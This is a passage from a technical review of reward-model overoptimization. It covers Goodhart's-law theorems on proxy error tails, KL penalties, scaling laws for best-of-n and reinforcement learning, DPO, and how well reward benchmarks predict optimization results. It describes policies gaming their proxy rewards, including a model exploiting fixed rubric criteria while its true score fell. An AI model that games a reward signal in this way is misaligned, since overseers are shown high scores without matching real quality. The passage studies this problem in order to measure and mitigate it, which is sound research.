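| Power law | Shrinks towards 1 | Rises, then returns to 0.5 |

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out the cases of exponential and power-law error. If the error is exponential with a mean of 0.1 and uncorrelated with the true value, the proxy's correlation with the true value is about 0.94. As the selection threshold rises, the average true value levels off at 0.9, which is 80% of the possible gain from 0.5 to 1. With a power law, an error of 100 is not much rarer than an error of 99, so an option worth 1 is barely more likely than an option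 worth 0 to clear a threshold of 100. As the threshold rises further, the average true value returns to 0.5.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two theorems about the same kind of selection when true values have no upper limit. Both assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean.

- **Heavy-tailed error.** Suppose X is subexponential, which means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, it is almost always because one of them is. Power laws and lognormal distributions are examples. Suppose also that for some p > 1, tᵖ·P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero, so that extreme true values are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors. Then the average of V given U ≥ t returns to its unselected average as t grows.
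- **Light-tailed error.** Suppose P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero, as it does for a normal error, and V has no upper limit. Then the average of V given U > t grows without limit.

Kwa and Thomas attribute the difference to how options reach extreme totals. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the draws that exceed four standard deviations also exceed five, so a high total is more likely to come from a fairly large V and a fairly large X than from an enormous value of either one. With heavy tails, each extra unit lowers the probability by a smaller proportion the further out one goes, so a high total is most likely to come almost entirely from one part, which is the error if errors have the heavier tail.

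Kwa and colleagues call the heavy-tailed outcome "catastrophic Goodhart". Their theorem proves that extreme selection ends up no better than no selection, which is milder than the name may suggest. When the true value has a heavier tail than the error, the proxy becomes a better guide to it as selection gets stronger. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the true value and the error both have power-law tails and the error has the thinner one, the correlation between proxy and true value among the top candidates approaches 1.

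The light-tail theorem is also weaker than it sounds, because it concerns the gain, not the fraction recovered. Suppose the density of V falls like exp(−v⁴) and the density of X like exp(−x²). In the most likely way to reach a high threshold t, V grows like the cube root of t. Selecting equally hard on V itself would make it grow like the square root of t, so the fraction recovered slowly falls to zero even though the gain has no limit.

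Nor does a theorem about the limit describe the route there. Suppose V is standard normal and the proxy is exact for 99% of responses but adds 10 to a random 1%. The error is bounded, so sufficiently strong selection produces unlimited gains. At ordinary levels of pressure the results are:

| n | Gain, picking by the truth | Gain, picking by the proxy | Fraction recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 98% |
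| 20 | 1.87 | 1.54 | 82% |
| 200 | 2.75 | 0.83 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.50 | 46% |

At n = 200, the sample usually contains one or two inflated responses, and one of them gets the highest proxy score regardless of its quality. By n = 1,000 there are about ten, and the best of them scores highest. This proxy has a pairwise accuracy of 99%, and the normal formula would therefore predict almost complete recovery at every n. Its correlation with true quality is only 0.71 because a few huge errors dominate the variance.

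As a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest never selecting a smaller share of candidates than √(1/r² − 1). For r = 0.99 this means keeping at least the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% would require r = 0.99995. The rule is too strict to apply everywhere. It would forbid selection that is harmless under normal errors. In their own example, with a power law for both the truth and the error, problems began only around the top one in four million, but the rule would have stopped selection at about one in 256.

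### KL penalties and heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty, which developers hope will stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors, fails to do so if the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the base policy. Heavy-tailed here means that the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than every decaying exponential function of x. In that case, for any target score and any KL budget, however small, some policy scores above the target while staying within the budget. The theorem holds even if the errors depend on the true reward.

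The proof moves a tiny amount of probability to very high scores. Suppose the chance that the proxy score U exceeds x is x⁻³ for x above 1. Raising the chance of exceeding 1,000 to 1% increases the average score by about 15 and requires 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of exceeding 100,000 to 0.01% also increases the average by about 15, but requires only 0.002 nats. In general, giving scores above t a probability of c/t requires about (c/t)·log(1/P(U > t)) nats. For heavy tails, this goes to zero as t grows. For an exponential tail with a mean of 1, a gain of 10 requires about 10 nats by this method, however large t is.

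If the true value V is light-tailed, then as a policy's KL divergence from the base policy shrinks to zero, so does any gain in V, even though the proxy score can grow without limit. But if V and X are independent and both light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and U has a continuous distribution, then the policy that maximizes the penalized reward achieves a true value that grows without limit as the penalty shrinks to zero.

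The heavy-tail result proves that bad policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores on 16,000 text samples from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, and scores on random token strings were ambiguous for one of the reward models. They then searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best string they found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.026 points of reward for 13 nats of KL divergence. A more powerful search might find worse errors, but these results suggest light tails.

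With light-tailed, independent errors, the true reward should keep growing as optimization increases, but Gao and colleagues had already seen it fall in experiments with reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of the true value.

### Errors that depend on the option

Kwa and Thomas give a reason to expect an option's measurement error to depend on its true value. Complicated plans tend to have larger effects, good or bad, and are also harder to evaluate, so the options with extreme true values may have the largest errors. The dependence can also help. For example, a formal proof may be an excellent answer that is unusually easy to check.

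Dependence is harmless to the correlation rule as long as everything remains jointly normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the true value have variance a, the error have variance b, and the two have covariance c. For a high threshold m on the proxy, the average true value is about

m·(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

If a is larger than b, then a + c must be positive, and selection keeps increasing the true value. The fraction recovered is still the correlation between the proxy and the truth, now (a + c)/√(a(a + b + 2c)). Majka and El-Mhamdi also prove that the correlation among the selected candidates falls to zero as m rises, and call this case "benign". A strict cutoff leaves candidates with nearly identical proxy scores, so the scores are little help in identifying the best one, even though the group keeps improving. A low correlation among the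 selected candidates is therefore weak evidence that a proxy has failed.

Without joint normality, a proxy can fail under strong selection even if its error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value V. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which V is standard normal and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is unbiased everywhere and exact for the best options, but ordinary options with lucky errors clear a high threshold far more often than excellent options do. Kwa and colleagues state that the average V of the selected options tends to 0 as the threshold rises. It actually tends to 1, because the ordinary options with V near 1 need the smallest errors to clear the threshold. Their conclusion still holds, since the best possible gain grows without limit and the fraction recovered therefore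 goes to zero. This proxy would do better under strong selection if its errors on the excellent options were larger.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which strong enough selection on the proxy drives the average true value to minus infinity. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but its tail is slightly heavier for worse options. Selection can make the outcome worse than the starting point only if the error depends on true value; independent error at worst wastes the optimizer's effort.

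Majka and El-Mhamdi find a similar reversal when the true value is exponentially distributed, with a minimum of zero. Low-value options have larger errors, and the overall error distribution has a power-law tail. As selection gets stronger, the average true value falls to zero, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. With independent errors, by contrast, heavier tails cause the harm. The harm here comes from how the errors are related to the true values, so measuring the overall error distribution would not reveal it.

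These constructions prove that such cases are possible but do not show how common they are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose users' tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen, using a proxy that underestimated the drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy's correlation with true user satisfaction was 0.8, but the version with the highest proxy score had a true score of 986, while the highest true score of any version was 56,539. They present the simulation as suggestive and do not claim that it represents real systems.

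Errors may also come from trade-offs. *Constructing Goodhart* uses the old story in which planners judged Soviet nail factories by the number of nails they made, and the factories responded by making huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. A factory with badly designed machines can often make more nails and better nails at once. After it has made all the easy improvements, it can only make more nails by making them smaller.

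A reader's example in the discussion of that post illustrates this numerically. The true value is x + y, the proxy is x, and the available options satisfy x² + y² ≤ 2. For options drawn evenly from this disc, the correlation is 0.71. Both of Brogden's conditions hold, so best-of-n on the proxy recovers 71% of the possible gain at every n. But if optimization starts at the best point, x = y = 1, where the true value is 2, raising x to its maximum of √2 forces y down to 0 and the true value falls to 1.41. Along the edge of the disc, the covariance between x and x + y is close to zero around x = y = 1 and becomes negative as x increases. A correlation measured on a broad collection of options can therefore be a poor guide to optimizing a policy that is already good.

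## How true reward rises and falls as reward models are optimized

The true reward can in theory keep rising, level off or fall as optimization gets stronger, depending on the proxy's errors. In experiments with reward models, it usually rises quickly, then more slowly, and in many experiments it eventually falls. Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this curve systematically, and later studies mostly reuse their set-up and formulas.

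### The original experiment

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses that a policy with 1.2 billion parameters had written to a broad range of instructions. They trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized against the proxies using best-of-n and PPO, running PPO mostly without a KL penalty. Under both methods, the gold reward rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising.

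One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, best-of-10 selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 selected a pothole, a defensible answer with a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores on single prompts are this erratic, and they rise and fall smoothly only when averaged over many prompts.

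Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and let the base policy's average gold reward be 0. The average gold reward then follows

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several shapes, so a good fit to the same data would prove little. For best-of-n they also made a real prediction. They chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then held up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right near the start of training. They kept it because the alternatives with a finite slope extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

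### Where the peak lies

The gold reward peaks where its derivative with respect to d is zero. For best-of-n this means a − 2b·d = 0. For reinforcement learning it means a − b·log d − b = 0. Solving for d and substituting back gives the rest:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | a/2b | exp(a/b − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | a²/4b | b·exp(a/b − 1) |
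| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | a/b | exp(a/b) |

(A figure caption in the original paper labels a/2b as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

The gain in true reward disappears at twice the peak distance under best-of-n (four times the KL divergence at the peak) and at e times the peak distance under reinforcement learning (about 7.4 times the KL divergence).

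### What a and b stand for

In the jointly normal case discussed earlier, the gain is linear in d, with a = √2·r·σ and b = 0. Here r is the correlation between the proxy and the true value, and σ is the standard deviation of the true value. A positive b is therefore a departure from the normal case.

Gao and colleagues interpret the constants similarly. The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d, and they attribute the difference between its slope and a to regressional Goodhart, the selection of ordinary noise. They attribute b mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy's scores become less reliable as optimization produces responses less like those it was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. This interpretation of the fitted curves is plausible, but the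 experiment did not measure the two effects separately.

If optimizing the gold reward itself would produce a gain of A·d, as it roughly does in the normal case, the best-of-n formula implies that the fraction recovered is (a − b·d)/A. This fraction falls linearly with d from the start, while the gold reward is still rising. By the time the gold reward peaks, at d = a/2b, the fraction has dropped to half its initial value.

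### What moves the curve

Larger proxies produce higher and later peaks in true reward. For best-of-n, both constants change smoothly with the logarithm of the number of proxy parameters. For reinforcement learning, the same a fits proxies of every size, and only b shrinks as the proxy grows. Because b appears in an exponent, a small reduction in b can shift the peak considerably. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises it from 1.36 to 1.79.

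More comparisons also raise the gold reward and reduce overoptimization, although Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how a and b depend on the amount of data. Proxies of every size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold reward, but going over the same comparisons four times did not.

The size of the policy mattered less than they expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. But both reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. They compared only two sizes, so they could easily have missed a trend.

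Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold reward. The policy moved along the same gold curve and stopped sooner, so the penalty had much the same effect as ending training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* describes a replication with open models, in which a penalty coefficient of 0.2 eliminated the fall in gold reward for single reward models but also significantly reduced performance. That would be expected if the penalty stopped the policy well short of the peak.

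The formula for reinforcement learning also predicts a benefit from collecting fresh comparisons during training. Suppose k successive reward models each guide the policy over a distance of d/k, with the same a and b every time. If the distances add up, the total gain is

d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

which is b·d·log k more than a single reward model would produce over the whole distance. The benefit comes from retraining the proxy before the policy has moved far from the responses it learned from. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it. It must fail when k is large, because the formula breaks down at short distances.

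### Comparing optimizers

The two formulas share the variable d, but KL divergence is not comparable across optimizers. Best-of-n only searches among responses the base policy produces. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, each step modifies the policy from the previous step, so KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A small, targeted change to a policy can also alter its behaviour substantially while KL divergence stays low.

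The two methods look much more alike when one plots the gold reward against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning still starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold, but it peaks at a higher gold reward.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on labelled pairs without first fitting a reward model. It scores each response y as c·log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π is the policy being trained and π₀ is the base policy, and fits these scores with the same Bradley–Terry loss used for reward models. A larger c keeps the policy closer to the base policy.

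Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in methods that do not train a separate reward model. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. For each they tried seven values of c. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Under all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. When c was small, most models did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data, so the decline did not depend on repeated exposure to the same pairs.

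Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fits about as well. The data therefore support a rise followed by a fall, but do not determine the exact shape of the curve.

The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, and the largest overoptimized much less. Under DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so enlarging it improves the proxy too. This result therefore need not contradict the earlier finding that policy size hardly matters.

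Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, all equally likely under the base policy, and the data contain two contradictory comparisons between the first and the second. The loss is lowest whenever the policy makes those two responses equally likely, even if it gives nearly all its probability to the third, which no labeler saw. Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network on one preference between two action sequences. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences not in the data.

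### How much gain the comparisons can support

If unseen responses are the problem, the amount of data should limit how far optimization can usefully go. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives such a limit. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the largest possible gain in true reward grows like the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

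In their model, the true rewards of a large universe of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is a candidate answer to a given prompt with probability p. The base policy picks a candidate without any knowledge of the rewards, so its average reward is μ. The optimized policy may use the comparisons in any way at all, which means that the limit holds for every possible reward model. Its gain is at most

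σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof has two halves, one for each term in the minimum.

The KL half starts from a standard inequality. For any quantity f, the average of f under one distribution P is at most the KL divergence of P from another distribution Q, plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under Q. Let P describe the optimized policy and Q the base policy, and let f = t·(R − μ), where R is the true reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. The base policy chooses without regard to reward, so R is normal under Q and the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

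gain ≤ K/t + t·σ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ·√(2K).

The data half counts the responses that the comparisons say anything about. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of these are candidates for a given prompt. Every other response still has an expected reward of μ, so choosing one adds nothing on average. The gain therefore cannot exceed the average of Z, the largest value of R − μ among the compared candidates, or zero if they all fall below μ. Since exp(t·Z) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t·(R − μ)) over those candidates, its average is at most (1 + 2pM)·exp(t²σ²/2). The average of t·Z is at most the logarithm of the average of exp(t·Z), so

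gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + t·σ²/2

and the best choice of t gives σ·√(2·log(1 + 2pM)).

A simple procedure achieves a gain within a factor of about √2 of this limit as the budgets grow. It uses the whole dataset to compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which reveals their complete ranking. It then draws about exp(K) of the ranked responses at random and picks the best. Random errors in the labels don't change the growth rate, although they can reduce the gain at any given size.

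Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, adding new prompts with 300 comparisons each. Then they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 other prompts, computed the best-of-n curve and recorded its highest gold reward. They also tested a second optimizer, which reweighted the pool of responses exponentially by proxy score. For best-of-n with the smallest proxy and clean labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward. Across all ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimizer, it explained between 94.7% and 99.2%.

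The experiment firmly rules out faster growth. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, a line in √M explained 80% of the variation and a line in M explained 57%. Growth in √(log M) is harder to establish, because log M only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, as M rises from 600 to 300,000. A line in log M explained 99.0% of the variation, and it fitted slightly better than √(log M) when the smallest proxy was trained on noisy labels. Statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies with clean labels.

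A KL budget K should grow like log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the possible gain unused, and a larger one adds risk without any further gain that the data can support. With ten times as many comparisons, the budget can rise by about 2.3 nats. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is close to log n − 1, n can grow in proportion to M. Even with p = 1, however, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data limit by only 37%.

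Nobody knows p for real prompts, so the rule gives the change in the budget but not its starting level. A developer could find the best budget by experiment on a small dataset, then use the rule to increase it. The published fits concern the height of the peak rather than its location, so support for this use is mostly theoretical.

### Why some curves fall and others level off

The limit on the gain does not by itself imply that true reward will fall. To prove that the limit is nearly achievable, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy that scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparisons. A response that appears in no comparison gets a score of μ, so optimization does not favor it. True reward then stops growing when the data run out, but never declines. A decline requires a proxy that gives high scores to bad responses, as trained reward models sometimes do with unfamiliar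 ones. A large error alone is not enough. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives the example of a proxy that overrates every response by the same constant, which can never cause a decline under best-of-n.

Wang and colleagues saw the gold reward level off. They trained Qwen and Llama policies against Qwen and Llama proxies for 600 steps, with three runs for each of the four pairings. In the first run with a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy, the gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while the proxy score kept rising. The capture index, the share of the proxy's gain without a matching gain in gold reward, rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. Its average at the end of training ranged from 0.41 to 0.66 across the four pairings. It was higher for Llama policies, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a weaker starting policy that left less real quality to gain.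 The gold reward ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report much larger declines. Their proxy was a small language model that checked responses against a written list of criteria, and a stronger model supplied the gold score. They trained Qwen models on medical and science questions and tested them on separate benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter medical model's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. The equivalent science model's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. A judge with a fixed bias could not cause this pattern, because it would shift every score by the same amount. Randomly omitting about half of the criteria at each training step reduced the science model's decline from 21.5 to 16.4 points, which suggests that the policy had been exploiting criteria that never changed.

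Studies may differ partly because their runs stopped at different points. Both formulas from Gao and colleagues are flat near the peak. As KL divergence increases from 0.64 to 1.44 times its value at the peak, the gold reward stays within 4% of its maximum under best-of-n and within about 2% under reinforcement learning. If a run ends in this range, the reward appears to plateau, even if it would fall in a longer run. Best-of-n experiments often stop even earlier. Wang and colleagues found no decline up to n = 256, which corresponds to a KL divergence of only 4.5 nats.

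Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau in their training runs to the KL penalty. When they reduced the penalty to a fifth of the standard one, the gold reward ended 0.067 standard deviations below its peak, against at most 0.007 with penalties stronger than the standard. This fits their explanation, but runs at the standard penalty ended 0.00 to 0.10 below their peaks, so a single fall of 0.067 is weak evidence. Model size probably doesn't explain the plateau, because *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports a clear fall with models of similar size, a proxy of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion. That experiment ran PPO for 15 epochs to test for overoptimization.

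Label quality also affects whether the gold score declines. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* describes a replication in which best-of-n against the average score of five reward models led to a decline when a quarter of the training labels were wrong, but not when all of them were right. Real labelers disagree at least that often, so experiments with clean gold labels may understate the problem. Declines also occur when the gold score doesn't come from another reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows best-of-n accuracy rising and then falling on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers.

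Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem that any bounded true reward has at most one turning point under best-of-n as n increases. The true reward can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall steadily, or fall and then rise. They use the result to justify an algorithm that searches for the best n.

The theorem is too broad as stated. In the earlier example of a proxy that is exact except for adding 10 to a random 1% of scores, the gain rises, falls and then rises again as n grows. Capping the true values at some large number would not change this. The conclusion holds if the average true reward, plotted against the proxy's percentile, has at most one turning point. Without that condition, a developer who raises n until the true reward starts to fall may stop at a local peak.

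## Does accuracy on labelled pairs predict the result of optimization?

If proxy scores and true values were jointly normal, pairwise accuracy would determine the fraction recovered, and evaluating a proxy would not require running an optimizer. Real reward models depart from joint normality, so only experiments can show how well accuracy predicts the result of optimization.

Wen and colleagues used the ten reward models described earlier to test whether accuracy predicts the result of optimization, treating each model in turn as the ground truth. They had made the models by fine-tuning the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model ten times on about 105,000 comparisons, flipping a different share of the labels each time. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response, and then measured the fraction recovered on the same prompts.

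| Agreement between accuracy and fraction recovered | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman (rank) correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate proxy | 0.63 | 0.52 |

A Kendall correlation of 0.66 means that when two cases differ in accuracy, the more accurate one also has the higher fraction recovered about 83% of the time. For PPO, the figure is about 73%. The last row covers using accuracy to choose a single proxy. Its value would be 1 if the most accurate of the nine proxies always produced the best policy, and a random choice would average about 0.31.

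Accuracy predicts the result of optimization much better than guessing does, but proxies with nearly the same accuracy often had quite different results. The true reward hardly declined under best-of-n when the gold model was the reward model with clean labels. When the gold model was instead the one with 15% of its labels flipped, the true reward declined under nearly every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as those in the first case.

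The PPO figure of 0.61 is uncertain. In an appendix on KL penalties, Wen and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.48 for PPO without a penalty, apparently the same setting, and do not explain the difference. Flipped labels are also a mild kind of error because they are random, whereas reward models from different developers may disagree for systematic reasons, such as a bias towards long answers.

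### Which pairs to compare

A benchmark's designer has to decide which responses to pair up, and this choice can make accuracy almost useless or highly informative. Kim and colleagues compared 16 designs using 14 public reward models and the 500 problems of MATH500, a standard mathematics test. For each design, they calculated how well the benchmark scores accounted for the degree of overoptimization, the area-based measure described earlier. They report r², the square of the correlation, so the 0.75 above would correspond to an r² of 0.56. These are the results for eight of the designs, with a Mistral policy and correctness as the true reward:

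| Correct responses | Wrong responses | Scoring | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | From a GPT-4 model without preference training | One pair | 0.03 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | From a GPT-4 model without preference training | One pair | 0.18 |
| Written by people | One, from varied models | One pair | 0.25 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from varied models | One pair | 0.82 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Three stylistic versions from GPT-4o | Correct must beat all three | 0.21 |
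| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, from varied models | Correct must beat all three | 0.92 |
| Three, from varied models | Three, from varied models | Average over the nine pairs | 0.89 |
| Three, from varied models | Three, from varied models | Every correct must beat every wrong | 0.94 |

The first row is the mathematics part of RewardBench. Its correct solutions were written by humans and average 219 tokens, while its wrong ones tend to be longer, so a reward model can score well by preferring short answers. One reward model with 1.4 billion parameters got 95% of these pairs right, but its accuracy fell to 20% when GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions in its own step-by-step style. Using this model to pick the best of 64 answers solved only 26% of the problems, compared with 56% for another reward model that got 80% of the original pairs right.

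Removing the difference in style helps only if the wrong responses are varied too. When a single model supplied the wrong responses, r² ranged from 0.50 to 0.75 depending on the model, compared with 0.82 for a mixture. Three stylistic versions of one wrong answer add little, because they mostly repeat the same mistake. An optimizer searches through many kinds of mistake and can select one that the benchmark never includes.

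With Llama as the policy, the last design's r² was 0.84 instead of 0.94, but the designs ranked in much the same order. Kim and colleagues also tried their approach on code and safety, with nine reward models and best-of-16. It predicted the code results better than two existing benchmarks. On safety, one of those benchmarks, RM-Bench, had a strong negative correlation with the results. The new design had a rank correlation above 0.6, but its r² was not statistically significant.

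Wen and colleagues found smaller gains from adding responses. Going from two responses per prompt to five raised the rank correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. When the total number of responses was fixed, having more responses to fewer prompts usually worked better than the reverse. But ranking five responses takes more human comparisons than ranking two, and when the number of comparisons was fixed, the advantage of more responses per prompt shrank for best-of-n and disappeared for PPO.

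Their small best-of-5 version of the fraction recovered predicted the full results no better than accuracy on the same five responses did, with correlations of about 0.67 for both optimizers. So a small optimization run is not necessarily a better test than a set of labelled pairs. The errors that matter at n = 1,280 may rarely appear among five responses.

The prompts used to measure accuracy also matter. Under best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the fraction recovered on mathematics. For accuracy on chat, code or safety prompts, the correlation was at most 0.34. This pattern did not appear under PPO, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt also changes the policy's answers to the others.

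### A good benchmark for one optimizer can mislead for another

Kim and colleagues trained the Mistral policy with PPO against ten of their reward models. The strict version of the three-against-three design had the highest r² with overoptimization in the table, but averaging over the nine pairs predicted the PPO results better, with an r² of 0.83 compared with 0.74.

They attribute this to how the two optimizers use scores. Best-of-n fails whenever a wrong response gets the top score, which is close to what the strict version tests. PPO learns from the scores of many responses, so partial improvements in ranking help it. The degree of overoptimization was measured with best-of-n, so a benchmark tuned to that measure is partly tuned to best-of-n.

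The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The ten PPO policies solved between 26.0% and 30.2% of the problems, and a score of 28% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Nine reward models used with the Llama policy gave a smaller gap in the same direction, 0.78 against 0.82.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found a much larger difference between optimizers. Their benchmark is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, mostly unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six categories, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the average best-of-16 result on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills.

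The 16 responses came from a fairly weak policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, chosen because stronger policies produced so many correct responses that the choice among them made less difference. The correlation of 0.87 was therefore measured where the reward model has a lot of influence, and it might be lower for a policy that is already good at the tests.

They then trained the same policy with PPO against 17 reward models. Before training, its average score on nine tests was 54.1.

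| Reward models | Benchmark score | Average test score after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own model family, trained on similar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three like these, but trained on flipped labels | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two from the policy's own family, trained only on other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |

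The three reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores of all 17 and the best results under best-of-16, but they barely improved the policy under PPO. Changing the KL penalty did not close the gap, and RewardBench, RM-Bench and another benchmark all failed to predict it.

Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should come from the same lineage as the policy. They recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own base model instead of downloading the reward model itself. It is unclear why lineage matters so much. They found that reward models give slightly higher scores to responses from the model they were built on, which might steer training in an unhelpful direction, but they did not show that this causes the poor results. Only three of the 17 runs used a reward model from another lineage, and all three reward models had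 the same base, so the rule needs testing on other families.

### Close competitors

In the table above, the first two groups differ greatly in both benchmark score and result. Across their twelve reward models, the published scores correlate with the results at 0.88, but without the three models trained on flipped labels, the correlation is −0.25. The benchmark easily distinguishes broken reward models from good ones, but it does not usefully rank the nine good ones.

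Part of the reason is that their PPO results are almost identical. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs, which is close to the peak of the true-reward curve. This hides any later decline, so reward models that differ in how soon they lead to overoptimization can look equally good.

There is also a general statistical reason to expect low correlations among similar models. Suppose the results of optimization rise in a straight line with accuracy, with the same amount of scatter everywhere, and the correlation is r. In a narrower group of models, whose accuracies have only k times the original standard deviation, the correlation becomes

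k·r / √(1 − r² + k²r²)

A correlation of 0.75 falls to 0.49 when the spread in accuracy is halved, and to 0.27 when it is quartered. This happens because the differences between models become small compared with the scatter, not because the benchmark or the reward models have got worse.

This makes correlations from different studies hard to compare. Wen and colleagues repeated their best-of-n experiment with two other sets of reward models. One set used base models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the other used the same base model with ten different amounts of training data. The correlation was much lower in the second set, and they suggest this may be because its models were so similar in accuracy.

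Developers usually choose among good reward models, so they care about the narrow range. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, studied nine popular reward models that had all done well on RewardBench. They drew 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they paired the response it scored highest, as the preferred one, with a response of random rank, as the rejected one. They trained nine policies on these pairs with DPO and put them on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. They collected 12,190 votes over six days.

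The resulting ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216. On the usual Elo scale, the best policy would beat the worst about 56% of the time. The untrained Llama model was rated 1178, and four of the nine trained policies scored slightly lower, though within the margin of error. So a good RewardBench score did not guarantee any improvement that voters could see. Among these nine models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings.

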